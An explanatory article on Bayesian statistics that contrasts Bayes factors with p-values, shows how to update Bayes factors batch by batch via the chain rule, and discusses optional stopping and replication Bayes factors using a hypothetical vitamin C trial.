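# Updating Bayes factors as data accumulate, and why p-values depend on the sampling plan

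## Bayes factors, p-values and stopping rules

Researchers often analyse the data from an experiment and then decide whether to collect more, such as when the result is promising but not convincing. Statisticians disagree about how this affects the evidence, and much of the disagreement depends on which of two numbers the researcher reports. A *Bayes factor* is the factor by which the data change the odds between two hypotheses. A *p-value* is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A researcher can calculate a Bayes factor after every observation, whether or not this was planned, but a p-value depends on the plan for collecting the data, including parts of the plan that were never carried out.

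Researchers commonly collect more data after checking whether their results are statistically significant. In *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* (Fraser, Parker and colleagues, 2018), 42% of the 807 ecologists and evolutionary biologists surveyed reported having done this. Earlier surveys had found 55.9% among psychologists in the United States and 53.2% among those in Italy. These figures are rough. Only 15% of the researchers Fraser's team contacted replied, and having done something at least once in a career is weak evidence of how often it affects published results. *Questionable Research Practices* (Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues, 2026) includes the habit among questionable research practices, which it describes as a grey area, valid or invalid depending on the context. For this habit, much of that context is mathematical.

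### The vitamin C experiment

In *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity* (1988), Berger and Berry describe a hypothetical trial of vitamin C against the common cold. It has 17 pairs of people, matched as closely as possible (ideally identical twins). A coin toss decides which member of each pair gets vitamin C and which gets a placebo, and neither the subjects nor the staff know who got what. After 24 hours, the investigator records which member has had more relief. There are no ties. Vitamin C does better in 13 pairs and the placebo in 4.

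Let θ be the chance that vitamin C does better in any one pair. The *null hypothesis*, H0, is that θ = 1/2, meaning that vitamin C has no effect and the 17 results are like tosses of a fair coin. The *alternative hypothesis*, H1, is that θ could be anything from 0 to 1. Under both hypotheses, the pairs are independent.

H0 is a *simple* hypothesis because it fixes one probability distribution for the data. H1 is *composite* because it allows many distributions, one for each value of θ. De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, illustrate the difference with "the coin is fair", which is simple, and "the coin is biased towards heads", which is composite because it allows any probability of heads above one half.

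To get a single probability for the data from a composite hypothesis, we have to decide how much weight to give each value of θ. These weights form the *prior distribution*, or prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, chosen before the data come in. The prior here is uniform, so equal stretches of the range from 0 to 1 get equal weight. This makes a θ between 0.7 and 0.8 as probable as a θ between 0.2 and 0.3, which would mean that vitamin C makes colds worse. Hardly anyone believes that. The uniform prior is a convenient starting point because it makes the arithmetic easy, but the experiment doesn't require it.

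### Computing the Bayes factor

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. For the 17 results in the order they arrived, each preference for vitamin C contributes a factor of θ and each preference for the placebo a factor of 1 − θ, so the likelihood is θ¹³(1 − θ)⁴. Under H0 this is (1/2)¹⁷, or 1 in 131,072.

Under H1 the likelihood has to be averaged over the prior, and the result is the *marginal likelihood*. With a uniform prior the average is an integral with a tidy answer:

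$$\int_0^1 \theta^{13}(1-\theta)^4\,d\theta = \frac{13!\,4!}{18!} = \frac{1}{42{,}840}$$

The general rule for x results of one kind and y of the other is x!y!/(x + y + 1)!. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reports that Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who did most to develop Bayesian testing, used this rule in his first significance tests in 1935. Under H0 the probability is fixed at 1/2, so there is nothing to average over and the marginal likelihood is (1/2)¹⁷.

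The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{13!\,4!/18!}{(1/2)^{17}} = \frac{131{,}072}{42{,}840} \approx 3.06$$

The subscript gives the order of the division, H1 over H0, so values above 1 favour the alternative. Many authors divide the other way and report BF01, which for these data is 0.33.

The Bayes factor is only about 3 because it averages over every value of θ that H1 allows. The best-fitting value, 13/17 or about 0.76, makes the data about 12.3 times as probable as H0 does. But only values between 0.5 and roughly 0.93 do better than H0. The rest, more than half of the range, do worse, and at θ = 0.2 the data are almost impossible. Averaging over the whole range reduces 12.3 to 3.06. Because a vague alternative includes values that fit poorly, a Bayes factor can favour H0 even though some value of θ always fits the data at least as well as 1/2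 does.

The same number comes out if the investigator ignores the order of the results and reports only the total. There are 2,380 orders in which 13 preferences for vitamin C and 4 for the placebo can arrive. Multiplying both marginal likelihoods by 2,380 gives 0.0182 under H0, the figure in Berger and Berry's article, and exactly 1/18 under H1, where the uniform prior makes all 18 possible totals equally probable. The 2,380 cancels in the ratio. Other splits of 17 pairs give other Bayes factors:

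| Vitamin C better | Placebo better | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0.185 | 0.056 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 1.18 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 3.06 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 10.7 |

A near-even split favours H0 by a factor of a little over 3. The table also shows how much a single pair can change the Bayes factor in a study this small. If one preference had gone the other way, it would have been 1.18 or 10.7. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes a sequential version of this test, in which the researcher keeps sampling until the Bayes factor reaches 3 in favour of either hypothesis, a threshold that the split of thirteen to four only just passes.

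### From prior odds to posterior odds

The odds on H1 are its probability divided by the probability of H0. *Prior odds* are the odds before the data, *posterior odds* the odds afterwards, and Bayes' theorem connects them by one multiplication:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_0 \mid \text{data})} = BF_{10} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys published this form of the theorem in 1921. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the name "Bayes factor" much later and credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had simply called it the "factor".

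A reader who thinks H0 and H1 equally probable beforehand has prior odds of 1 to 1. The Bayes factor of 3.06 makes the posterior odds 3.06 to 1, so the probability of H1 is 3.06/4.06, or about 0.75. A more sceptical reader, who has seen many cold remedies fail, might start with odds of 1 to 9 on H1, a probability of 0.10. This reader's posterior odds are 3.06/9 = 0.34, and the probability of H1 rises to 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. The sceptic still thinks it about three times as probable that vitamin C does nothing. A Bayes factor of 9 would bring the sceptic to even odds.

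Both readers used the same Bayes factor, 3.06. As *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) points out, the Bayes factor does not depend on the prior probabilities of H0 and H1. Berger and Berry conclude that an investigator can report the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own prior odds.

Occasionally the prior odds have a solid basis, unlike the odds that vitamin C works. Etz and Wagenmakers retell an example that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1932. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two random genes lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12, and then half of the offspring should show a new combination of the two traits. If the genes share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from zero to one half. Haldane supposed a family of 400 seedlings, of which 160 showed new combinations. The Bayes factor in favour of a shared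 chromosome is then about 386, which turns prior odds of 1 to 11 into posterior odds of 35 to 1.

The prior for θ does affect the Bayes factor. Berger and Berry let the reader set a ceiling on how effective vitamin C could be, and spread the prior evenly between that ceiling and the value equally far below 1/2. With even prior odds, a ceiling of 0.6 gives H0 a posterior probability of 0.41, or a BF10 of about 1.4. A ceiling of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.21 and a BF10 of about 3.7. They also show that 0.21 is the lowest probability possible under any prior that is symmetric about 1/2 and never increases away from it, so these priors give at best mild evidence against H0, with a BF10 of no more than about 3.8. Without such limits, the choice of prior can change which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed data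 with known variance, any significant two-sided result will favour H1 under one choice of prior variance and H0 under another.

The data also change the weights that H1 gives to the possible values of θ. A *posterior distribution*, proportional to the prior times the likelihood, replaces the uniform prior. Here it peaks at 13/17 and has a mean of 14/19, about 0.74. A researcher who tests more pairs can use this posterior as the new prior, compute a Bayes factor for the new pairs alone, and multiply it by 3.06 to get the Bayes factor for all the pairs.

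### P-values and the plan behind them

The American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). In a test of H0, the model is H0. To calculate the p-value, the researcher lists every result the experiment could have produced, picks out those that depart from H0 at least as much as the actual one, and adds up their probabilities under H0.

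The p-value takes into account results that did not occur because the probability of the observed result means little without something to compare it with. In a large experiment, every single result is improbable. Even with 17 pairs, the most probable totals under H0, 8 and 9, have a probability of only 0.185 each, and with thousands of pairs no exact total would reach 0.05. The Bayes factor compares the probability of the observed result under H0 with its probability under H1. The p-value needs no explicit H1 because it compares the observed result with all the other results possible under H0.

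Many researchers reject H0 if the p-value is at or below some threshold, usually 0.05. The *type I error rate* of this procedure is the probability that it rejects H0 when H0 is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define a p-value by a guarantee about this probability. If H0 is true, the p-value is at or below α with probability at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. A researcher who rejects H0 whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 therefore has a type I error rate of at most 5%.

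The difficulty is that the list of every result the experiment could have produced depends on the *sampling plan*, the full rule for collecting data, including every circumstance in which collection would stop. The *stopping rule* is the part of the plan that determines, given the data so far, whether to stop or continue. It may ignore the results, as "stop after 17 pairs" does, or depend on them, as in an example from Chugg and colleagues, "stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05". It cannot use data that have yet to arrive. Two investigators with different stopping rules can get the same 13 and 4 but have different lists of possible results, and Berger and Berry get a p-value of 0.049 from one plan and 0.021 from another.

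*Optional stopping* means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* (Sadibolova and Terhune, 2025) gives the example of a psychologist who runs her first analysis after 20 participants and repeats it after each new one. She stops at 26, when the result meets her criterion, whereas a conventional fixed plan might have required 42. Most methodologists regard optional stopping as bad practice if the criterion is a p-value below 0.05, because every extra look is another chance to reject a true H0. Opinion is more favourable if the criterion is a Bayes factor above 3 or below 1/3, and that method is spreading, though it has persistent critics, including de Heide and Grünwald.

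Part of the dispute over Bayes factors and p-values comes from treating them as measures of the same thing. A Bayes factor measures how far the data shift the odds between two stated hypotheses, while a p-value measures how often a procedure would give results at least this extreme if H0 were true. Chugg and colleagues trace these aims to separate traditions: Bayesians want to measure how much the data raise or lower support for a hypothesis, while the followers of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson want to limit how often a method gives misleading results. Strict followers of Neyman and Pearson deny that a p-value measures evidence and use it only as an input to a decision.

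Neither number is the probability that H0 is true. People often read the p-value that way, and Wasserstein and Lazar's statement warns against it. The mistake is large in the vitamin C experiment, where both of Berger and Berry's p-values are below 0.05, but the reader who began with even odds should now give H0 a probability of about 0.25, and the sceptic about 0.75.

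## How to update a Bayes factor batch by batch

Suppose the vitamin C investigator analyses the first 10 pairs, in which vitamin C does better 8 times and the placebo twice, and then tests the other 7, which split 5 to 2 in favour of vitamin C. The Bayes factor for all 17 pairs is still 3.06. The investigator can also get this number by multiplying the Bayes factors for the two batches, as long as the calculation for the second batch uses what the investigator learned about θ from the first.

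### The chain rule

Call the first batch A and the second B. Under any hypothesis H, the probability of both batches is the probability of A times the probability of B given A:

$$p(A,B \mid H) = p(A \mid H)\,p(B \mid A,H)$$

This is just the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any data and any hypothesis. Dividing the equation for H1 by the equation for H0 gives the chain rule for Bayes factors:

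$$BF_{10}(A,B) = BF_{10}(A) \times BF_{10}(B \mid A)$$

The last term is a *conditional Bayes factor*, the probability of B given A under H1 divided by the same probability under H0.

To compute it, we need to know what a hypothesis with an unknown θ predicts for B once A is in. Let π(θ) be the prior, and suppose that the batches are independent for any fixed θ. Then

$$p(A,B \mid H) = \int p(A \mid \theta)\,p(B \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta = p(A \mid H)\int p(B \mid \theta)\left[\frac{p(A \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p(A \mid H)}\right]d\theta$$

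The term in square brackets is the posterior distribution after A, so the probability of B given A is the likelihood of B averaged over that posterior. Schwaferts and Augustin (2021) give a longer version of this proof in *Updating Consistency in Bayes Factors* and conclude that two successive updates lead to the same posterior odds as one update on all the data.

Nothing limits the rule to two batches. With n observations, it becomes

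$$BF_{10}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},H_1)}{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},H_0)}$$

Each new observation multiplies the Bayes factor by the probability of that observation under H1 divided by its probability under H0, both calculated given the earlier data. With a uniform prior on θ, after s preferences for vitamin C and f for the placebo, H1 gives a probability of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) that vitamin C does better in the next pair. H0 always gives 1/2. The first pair therefore leaves the Bayes factor at 1 whatever its result, because both probabilities are 1/2. After 13 preferences for vitamin C and 4 for the placebo, H1 gives vitamin C a probability of 14/19 of doing better in the next pair. An eighteenth pair would multiply the current Bayes factor of 3.06 by 1.47 if vitamin C did better, giving 4.51, and by 0.53 if the placebo did, giving 1.61. The investigator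 can stop after any pair and report the current value, and Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove that the calculation does not depend on the stopping rule.

The order of the batches doesn't affect the final Bayes factor either, though it does change the individual factors. If the 5-to-2 batch comes first, its Bayes factor is 0.76, slightly in favour of H0. The 8-to-2 batch then has a conditional Bayes factor of 4.02, and the product is again 3.06. The same ten pairs have a Bayes factor of 2.07 if they come first and 4.02 if they come second. A batch therefore doesn't carry a fixed amount of evidence, at least when θ is unknown, because its Bayes factor depends on how earlier data have changed the distribution of θ under H1. Jeffreys stated the general result in a 1938 paper on significance tests with several degrees of freedom, writing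 that "it does not matter in what order we introduce our data" provided that we start and finish with the same data. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes the passage in *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles.

The final Bayes factor is the same whether the researcher analyses the data all at once, in batches or one observation at a time. Statisticians call this property *coherence*.

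### Adding logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) calls the logarithm of BF10 the weight of evidence. With natural logarithms, the vitamin C batches contribute 0.73 and 0.39, which add up to 1.12, the logarithm of 3.06.

The log scale also makes evidence for H1 and evidence for H0 symmetric. Bayes factors that favor H1 range from 1 to infinity, but those that favor H0 lie between 0 and 1, so on an ordinary scale 1/20 looks much less impressive than 20. Their natural logarithms, −3.0 and 3.0, are equally far from zero. The next post in the blog's series, *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part III*, uses this symmetry to draw a "coherence plot", with one bar for each batch, to the left or right of zero, and another for their sum.

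Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, start from the same sum. A model's log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to each observation given the earlier ones, and the observations can be taken in any order. If we score each hypothesis's forecasts by these log probabilities, the log Bayes factor is the difference between the two total scores.

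### Simple hypotheses have nothing to learn

If both hypotheses are simple and the observations are independent, the factors are plain likelihood ratios. Suppose H1 were that θ is exactly 0.7. Each preference for vitamin C would then multiply the Bayes factor by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each preference for the placebo by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, regardless of the earlier observations. The first batch would give 1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.31 and the second 1.4⁵ × 0.6² = 1.94, for a total of 10.3. Each batch would give the same factor whether it came first or second, and two laboratories could compute their Bayes factors separately and multiply them.

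The composite H1 is different because its forecasts improve as the data come in. The pairs are independent for any fixed θ, but not once we average over an unknown θ, since a run of preferences for vitamin C raises the probability that the next pair will also favor vitamin C. The researcher therefore has to update the prior for θ between batches.

### The procedure

1. Before seeing any data, state the prior odds on H1 and a prior for every unknown parameter under each hypothesis. These priors should not depend on how much data the researcher plans to collect, or the updating can break down.
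2. Compute the marginal likelihood of the first batch under each hypothesis, and divide the one for H1 by the one for H0.
3. Under each hypothesis separately, multiply the prior for the parameters by the likelihood of the batch and rescale the result to a total of 1.
4. Use these posteriors as the priors for the next batch, and compute its conditional Bayes factor.
5. Multiply the running Bayes factor by the new one, and go back to step 3 if there are more data.

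The final Bayes factor applies to the original prior odds. A researcher who has updated the odds after each batch should multiply the latest odds by only the latest conditional Bayes factor, because those odds already account for the earlier batches.

For data like the vitamin C results, the *beta distribution* makes step 3 easy. Its density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and the uniform prior is beta(1, 1). After s results of one kind and f of the other, a beta(a, b) prior becomes a beta(a + s, b + f) posterior. The first vitamin C batch turns beta(1, 1) into beta(9, 3), which has a mean of 0.75. H0 has no unknown parameter, so there is no parameter distribution to update under H0.

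The probability of a particular sequence with s and f results, averaged over a beta(a, b) prior, is

$$\frac{B(a+s,\,b+f)}{B(a,b)}, \qquad B(a,b) = \frac{(a-1)!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b-1)!}$$

For the first batch, this gives 8!2!/11! = 1/495, compared with (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 under H0. For the second batch, which starts from beta(9, 3), it gives 495/42,840, or about 1/86.5, compared with (1/2)⁷ = 1/128 under H0.

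| Batch | Prior for θ under H1 | Probability under H1 | Probability under H0 | Factor | Running BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | beta(1, 1) | 1/495 | 1/1,024 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 5 to 2 | beta(9, 3) | 1/86.5 | 1/128 | 1.48 | 3.06 |

A reader with even prior odds would already give H1 a probability of 0.67 after the first batch.

### Restarting from the original prior

An easy mistake is to use the uniform prior again for the second batch, which ignores the first. The probability of the second batch under H1 is then only 5!2!/8! = 1/168, less than the 1/128 under H0, so its Bayes factor is 0.76. Multiplying the two batches' Bayes factors gives 2.07 × 0.76 = 1.58, about half the correct value. The second batch should strengthen the case for H1 but instead weakens it, because the prior under H1 is again spread over every value of θ.

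Schwaferts and Augustin describe how this could happen. Two teams study the same question with the same design, hypotheses and priors, and each publishes a Bayes factor. A meta-analyst then multiplies the two, on the plausible grounds that each is the amount by which a study should change the odds.

Jeffreys may have encouraged this. In *Further significance tests* (1936), he wrote that the total effect of successive batches of information can be found by multiplying the values that the investigations give separately. That is correct if each investigation takes the earlier ones into account, and his notation does include previous knowledge, but a reader could easily miss the condition. In *Theory of Probability*, he states explicitly that simply multiplying the results of separate tests is wrong, because the posterior from each sample is the prior for the next.

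The book's example is a sample of 1,000 trials, divided into nine groups, to test for an even chance. Converted to BF10, Jeffreys's approximate formula is

$$BF_{10} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}\;e^{\chi^2/2}$$

where n is the number of trials and χ² is the squared distance from an even split, measured in standard errors. Suppose the full sample is three standard errors away, which means a split of about 547 to 453. Then χ² is 9 and the Bayes factor is about 3.6 in favour of H1. A ninth of the sample with the same proportions is only one standard error away, and on its own it has a Bayes factor of about 0.2, or 5 to 1 in favour of H0. Multiplying nine of those together gives odds of more than 2 million to 1 for H0, from data that actually favour H1. In the correct calculation, the first group already narrows θ to a small range near the observed proportion, so H1 makes much sharper forecasts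 for the other eight.

### Five successes, then five failures

Wagenmakers gives an example small enough to follow one observation at a time. In a fictitious trial of chiropractic treatment for neck pain, one patient in each of 10 pairs gets the treatment and the other gets a sham. The treated patient does better in 5 pairs (successes) and the other patient does better in 5 (failures). With a uniform prior, BF10 is 0.37, so the data favour H0 by a factor of 2.71, as expected from an even split.

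Now suppose that all the successes came first. Five successes and no failures give a Bayes factor of 5.33 in favour of H1. The posterior for θ under H1 is beta(6, 1), which is concentrated near 1, so most of the remaining pairs should be successes too if H1 is true. But all five are failures. The probability of this outcome was 0.0022 under H1 and 0.0313 under H0, so the conditional Bayes factor is 0.069, or about 14.44 in favour of H0. Multiplying the two Bayes factors for H1, 5.33 and 0.069, gives a final Bayes factor of 2.71 in favour of H0. In logarithms of BF10, the sum is 1.67 − 2.67 = −1.00.

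Most of the reversal comes early. The first failure multiplies the Bayes factor by 2/7, taking it from 5.33 to 1.52. The next four bring it to 0.76, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.37. Each failure lowers the Bayes factor by a smaller proportion than the one before, because the probability of failure predicted under H1 rises with each failure observed.

A researcher who reused the uniform prior for the second batch would again get a Bayes factor of 5.33 for H1, because five straight failures are as far from an even chance as five straight successes. Multiplying the two Bayes factors would give 28.4 in favour of an effect, even though the data contain equal numbers of successes and failures. Wagenmakers chose an unusual sequence to make the point vivid, but the arithmetic works the same way however the data are divided.

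### Does coherence excuse sensitivity to the prior?

Many statisticians consider the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior its main weakness, and some have proposed more robust methods of comparing models. Wagenmakers replies that coherence depends on this sensitivity, so a method without it will produce contradictory results.

The example supports much of this. The same five failures must give a Bayes factor of 5.33 in favor of H1 on their own, but 14.44 in favor of H0 after five successes. Only the prior differs between the two calculations. A method that ignored the prior would give the same Bayes factor for the failures both times, so at least one of its totals would be wrong.

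Wagenmakers speculates that any method of model selection other than the Bayes factor is either equivalent to it or incoherent. Fong and Holmes prove something close to this for a broad class of methods, which score a model by adding up how well it predicts each observation from the earlier ones. If the total must not depend on how the analyst orders or divides the data, then in standard Bayesian inference each observation's score has to be its log predictive probability, and the total the log marginal likelihood.

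But the chain rule works from any starting prior. Suppose the vitamin C investigator rules out harm and spreads the prior evenly between 0.5 and 1. The Bayes factor is then about 4.00 for the first batch, 1.51 for the second, and 6.0 for all 17 pairs together. This analysis is as coherent as the one that ended at 3.06, so the choice between them depends on whether vitamin C could plausibly make colds worse.

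The problem is worse for parameters with no natural limits, where an analyst with little prior knowledge might choose a very wide prior to be safe. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) gives an example with a parameter of about unit size and a prior centred on zero. If the data are informative, increasing the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 cuts the marginal likelihood about tenfold but barely changes the posterior. If only H1 contains the parameter, BF10 also falls about tenfold. Two researchers could therefore reach almost the same estimate of an effect's size but report Bayes factors of 5 and 0.5 for its existence.

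Fong and Holmes show this in a regression with 100 simulated observations, where the true relationship is a straight line with a slope of 0.5. They compare a model that includes the slope with one that doesn't. The marginal likelihoods they report give a Bayes factor in favour of the slope of about 26 when its prior variance is 0.1, and about 13 when the variance is 1. When the variance is 10,000, the Bayes factor is 0.14, which favours the wrong model by about 7 to 1.

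A very wide prior lowers a model's marginal likelihood because the model predicts terribly until it has seen a few observations, and those early predictions count along with the rest. Fong and Holmes calculate that 10% of the terms in the score come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. They propose training each model on part of the data, scoring it only on the remainder, and averaging over the possible ways of dividing the data. The straight line scored best under all three priors, whether 10%, 50% or 90% of the data were used for training. They acknowledge that this method is no longer fully coherent. The score still doesn't depend on the order of the observations within the training set or the test set, but the training data no longer count as evidence about which model is right.

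Wagenmakers's argument conflates two kinds of sensitivity to the prior. A coherent method has to respond when earlier data change the prior. It responds to the arbitrary width of a vague starting prior only because it also counts the first few observations as evidence. Researchers who have good reasons for their starting prior should want those observations to count. But if a researcher picked a standard deviation of 1,000 just to be safe, the evidence from those observations mostly reflects that choice, and it seems reasonable to give up some coherence to avoid this. Wagenmakers recognises that some Bayesians accept mild incoherence to use convenient default priors, but he sides with those who don't.

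### What to carry forward

The current Bayes factor is not enough to calculate the next one, because the effect of a new batch also depends on the earlier data. For example, suppose two trials both start from a uniform prior. Vitamin C does better in 13 of 17 pairs in the first trial, but in only 4 of 17 in the second. Both trials have a Bayes factor of 3.06, because the alternative allows effects in either direction. If each trial then adds 7 pairs that split 5 to 2 in favour of vitamin C, the new pairs multiply the first Bayes factor by 1.63, giving 4.99, and the second by 0.17, giving 0.51.

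Schwaferts and Augustin conclude that researchers need to report the posterior distributions under both hypotheses as well as the Bayes factor. This requirement is slightly stronger than necessary, since anyone with the original priors and the raw data can recompute the posteriors. For the vitamin C trial, "uniform prior, 13 and 4" is a complete record. In more complicated models, where the posterior has no simple formula, sharing the data may be easier.

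They also point out that updating changes what the hypotheses mean. At first, H1 gives every value of θ equal weight. After the first batch, it is closer to "θ is probably around 0.75". The factor of 1.48 for the second batch compares this narrower claim with H0, so presenting it as a new test of the original H1 would be misleading.

### Replication Bayes factors

In a replication study, researchers often want to test that sharper claim. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) treats the original study as batch A and the replication as batch B. The conditional Bayes factor for B, called the *replication Bayes factor*, compares a sceptic's hypothesis that there is no effect with a proponent's hypothesis that there is an effect like the one in the original study.

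Their first example comes from research on whether great apes understand that others can hold false beliefs. The researchers recorded whether each ape looked first at the place where a person falsely believed an object to be. In the first experiment, 20 of 30 apes did so, and with a uniform prior the Bayes factor is 1.153, almost no evidence either way. In the second, 17 of 22 did. Starting from the posterior of the first experiment, beta(21, 11), the replication Bayes factor is 16.448. Multiplying the two Bayes factors gives 18.96, the same as for the pooled data, 37 of 52. Restarting from the uniform prior would have given a Bayes factor of only 6.9 for the second experiment. The first experiment provided little evidence for an effect, but it showed roughly how large the effect would be if there was one, which made the proponent's prediction much more precise. However, 18.96 is probably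 too high, because the calculation treats all 52 looks as independent, and 29 of the 30 apes in the second experiment had also taken part in the first.

Ly and colleagues also provide a shortcut. Rearranging the chain rule gives

$$BF_{10}(B \mid A) = \frac{BF_{10}(A,B)}{BF_{10}(A)}$$

so a researcher can run an ordinary Bayes factor test on the pooled data, run it again on the original data, and divide. This avoids having to enter the first posterior into the software as a prior. That is useful even for the common t test, which compares two averages, because the posterior for the effect size has no standard form and an earlier version of the method had to approximate it.

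They apply the shortcut to an experiment in which golfers made 65% of their putts after hearing that their ball was lucky, compared with 48% in a control group. The original result was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its Bayes factor was only 1.82. In a replication with 124 participants, the difference was 2 percentage points. The pooled data have a Bayes factor of 0.318. Dividing this by the original Bayes factor gives a replication Bayes factor of 0.318/1.82 = 0.175, which favours the sceptic by 5.7 to 1. In another example, about whether people judge valuable things to be rarer, the original Bayes factor is 2.88 and the pooled one is 0.298, so the replication favours the sceptic by 9.7 to 1.

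Pooling can go wrong when the studies differ in something other than the effect. Most tests involve *nuisance parameters*, unknown quantities that appear in both hypotheses but aren't being tested, such as an overall average or a variance. Ly and colleagues imagine a replication that finds the same difference between conditions as the original, but with participants who are all 150 milliseconds slower. Combining the raw data inflates the variance, which can make a successful replication look like a failure. They recommend adjusting for such shifts before combining the data, for example by subtracting each study's average.

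The replication Bayes factor can also favour H1 when the replication contradicts the original finding. If an original study had 5 successes and no failures, and the replication had 20 failures and no successes, the replication Bayes factor would be 4.6 in favour of H1, because θ = 1/2 gives 20 failures in a row an even lower probability than the proponent does. Ly and colleagues call this the replication paradox and resolve it by restricting H1 to effects in one direction.

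### When studies do not share a parameter

All of these calculations assume that θ is the same in every batch. That is plausible for 17 pairs in a single trial, but less so for trials in different countries with different doses. If each study has its own θ, the posterior from the first study is the wrong prior for the second, because it describes the first study's θ.

At the opposite extreme, the studies might have nothing in common. Suppose that under H1 each vitamin C batch had its own θ, drawn separately from the uniform prior. The first batch would then contain no information about the second θ, so the marginal likelihoods would multiply and the correct Bayes factor would be 2.07 × 0.76 = 1.58. The restarted calculation is therefore valid under this model, but few people would assume separate θs within a single trial. Dividing 3.06 by 1.58 gives a Bayes factor of 1.94 in favour of one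 shared θ over two unrelated ones, which is weak evidence from so few pairs.

Real studies usually fall somewhere in between. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025) describes updating across a series of studies and stresses that this requires a joint model connecting the quantity of interest to all the data. In a *random effects* model, for instance, each study has its own effect, and these effects vary around a common average. The researcher carries forward the posterior for the average and the amount of variation, and uses it to predict the next study. Datta and colleagues similarly assume that the effects in replicated experiments come independently from priors centred on a common effect size. For any fixed prior of this kind, the analyst can multiply the separate Bayes factors. If the common effect size is unknown, the analyst has to average over it once for all the studies together,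 because averaging separately for each study would repeat the mistake of restarting from the original prior, this time for the common effect size.

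## What holds when you stop because of the data

Suppose the vitamin C investigator checked the Bayes factor after every pair. After 16 pairs it was 2.12. The next pair favoured vitamin C, the Bayes factor rose to 3.06, and the investigator stopped because it had passed 3. The chain rule gives 3.06 for these data however they arrived. But because it takes the data as given, it doesn't settle whether people who stop at favourable moments will get too many favourable results.

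In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote that it was entirely appropriate to "collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". Many Bayesians have since made similar claims. Hendriksen and colleagues find that such claims can mean three things: that the value of the Bayes factor does not depend on the stopping rule, that the posterior odds remain accurate (*calibration*), or that strong evidence against a true H0 remains rare. All three have been proved, but under different conditions, and the best-known recent dispute about optional stopping came largely from confusing them.

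### Why the stopping rule cancels

The investigator observes the results and also the fact that the study stopped when it did. Under any hypothesis H, the probability of both is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n,\ \text{stop at } n \mid H) = P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid H)\;P(\text{stop at } n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n, H)$$

Under a rule such as "stop once BF10 reaches 3", the results alone determine when the study stops. The last term is therefore 1 under both H0 and H1 for any sequence of results on which the study could have ended. Dividing the equation for H1 by the equation for H0 leaves the ordinary Bayes factor.

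The rule can also involve chance. Suppose the investigator rolls a die after each pair and stops at the first six. Whatever the results, the probability of stopping at the seventeenth pair is (5/6)¹⁶ × 1/6, or about 0.009. This factor multiplies both marginal likelihoods, so their ratio is still 3.06. Hendriksen and colleagues note that the rule can even have an unknown parameter, such as the investigator's patience, provided that the parameter is independent of the hypotheses before any data are collected.

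The proof requires a *noninformative* stopping rule, which means that, given the observed data, the probability of stopping doesn't depend on which hypothesis or parameter value is true. Stopping because the Bayes factor looks good meets this condition. Such a Bayes factor is more common when vitamin C works, but whether vitamin C works affects the decision to stop only through the results, which the Bayes factor already takes into account. The prior must not depend on the stopping rule either, but some standard priors do.

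### Informative stopping rules

A stopping rule is *informative* if the decision to stop provides evidence about the hypotheses beyond what is in the recorded data. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, repeat an example from Edwards, Lindman and Savage. An experimenter sets out to count the lions that drink at a watering hole, but lions chase him away before he has seen any drink. His recorded count is zero, but his reason for leaving is good evidence that there are lions nearby.

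Something similar could happen in the vitamin C trial. Suppose a colleague has seen the results of a larger trial and decides after the seventeenth pair whether to end this one. Regardless of the 17 results, she would end it with probability 0.8 if vitamin C works and 0.2 if it doesn't. If she ends it, the stopping terms no longer cancel. Their ratio is 4, so the correct Bayes factor is 3.06 × 4 = 12.2. An analyst who knows about the colleague can treat her decision as one more piece of data.

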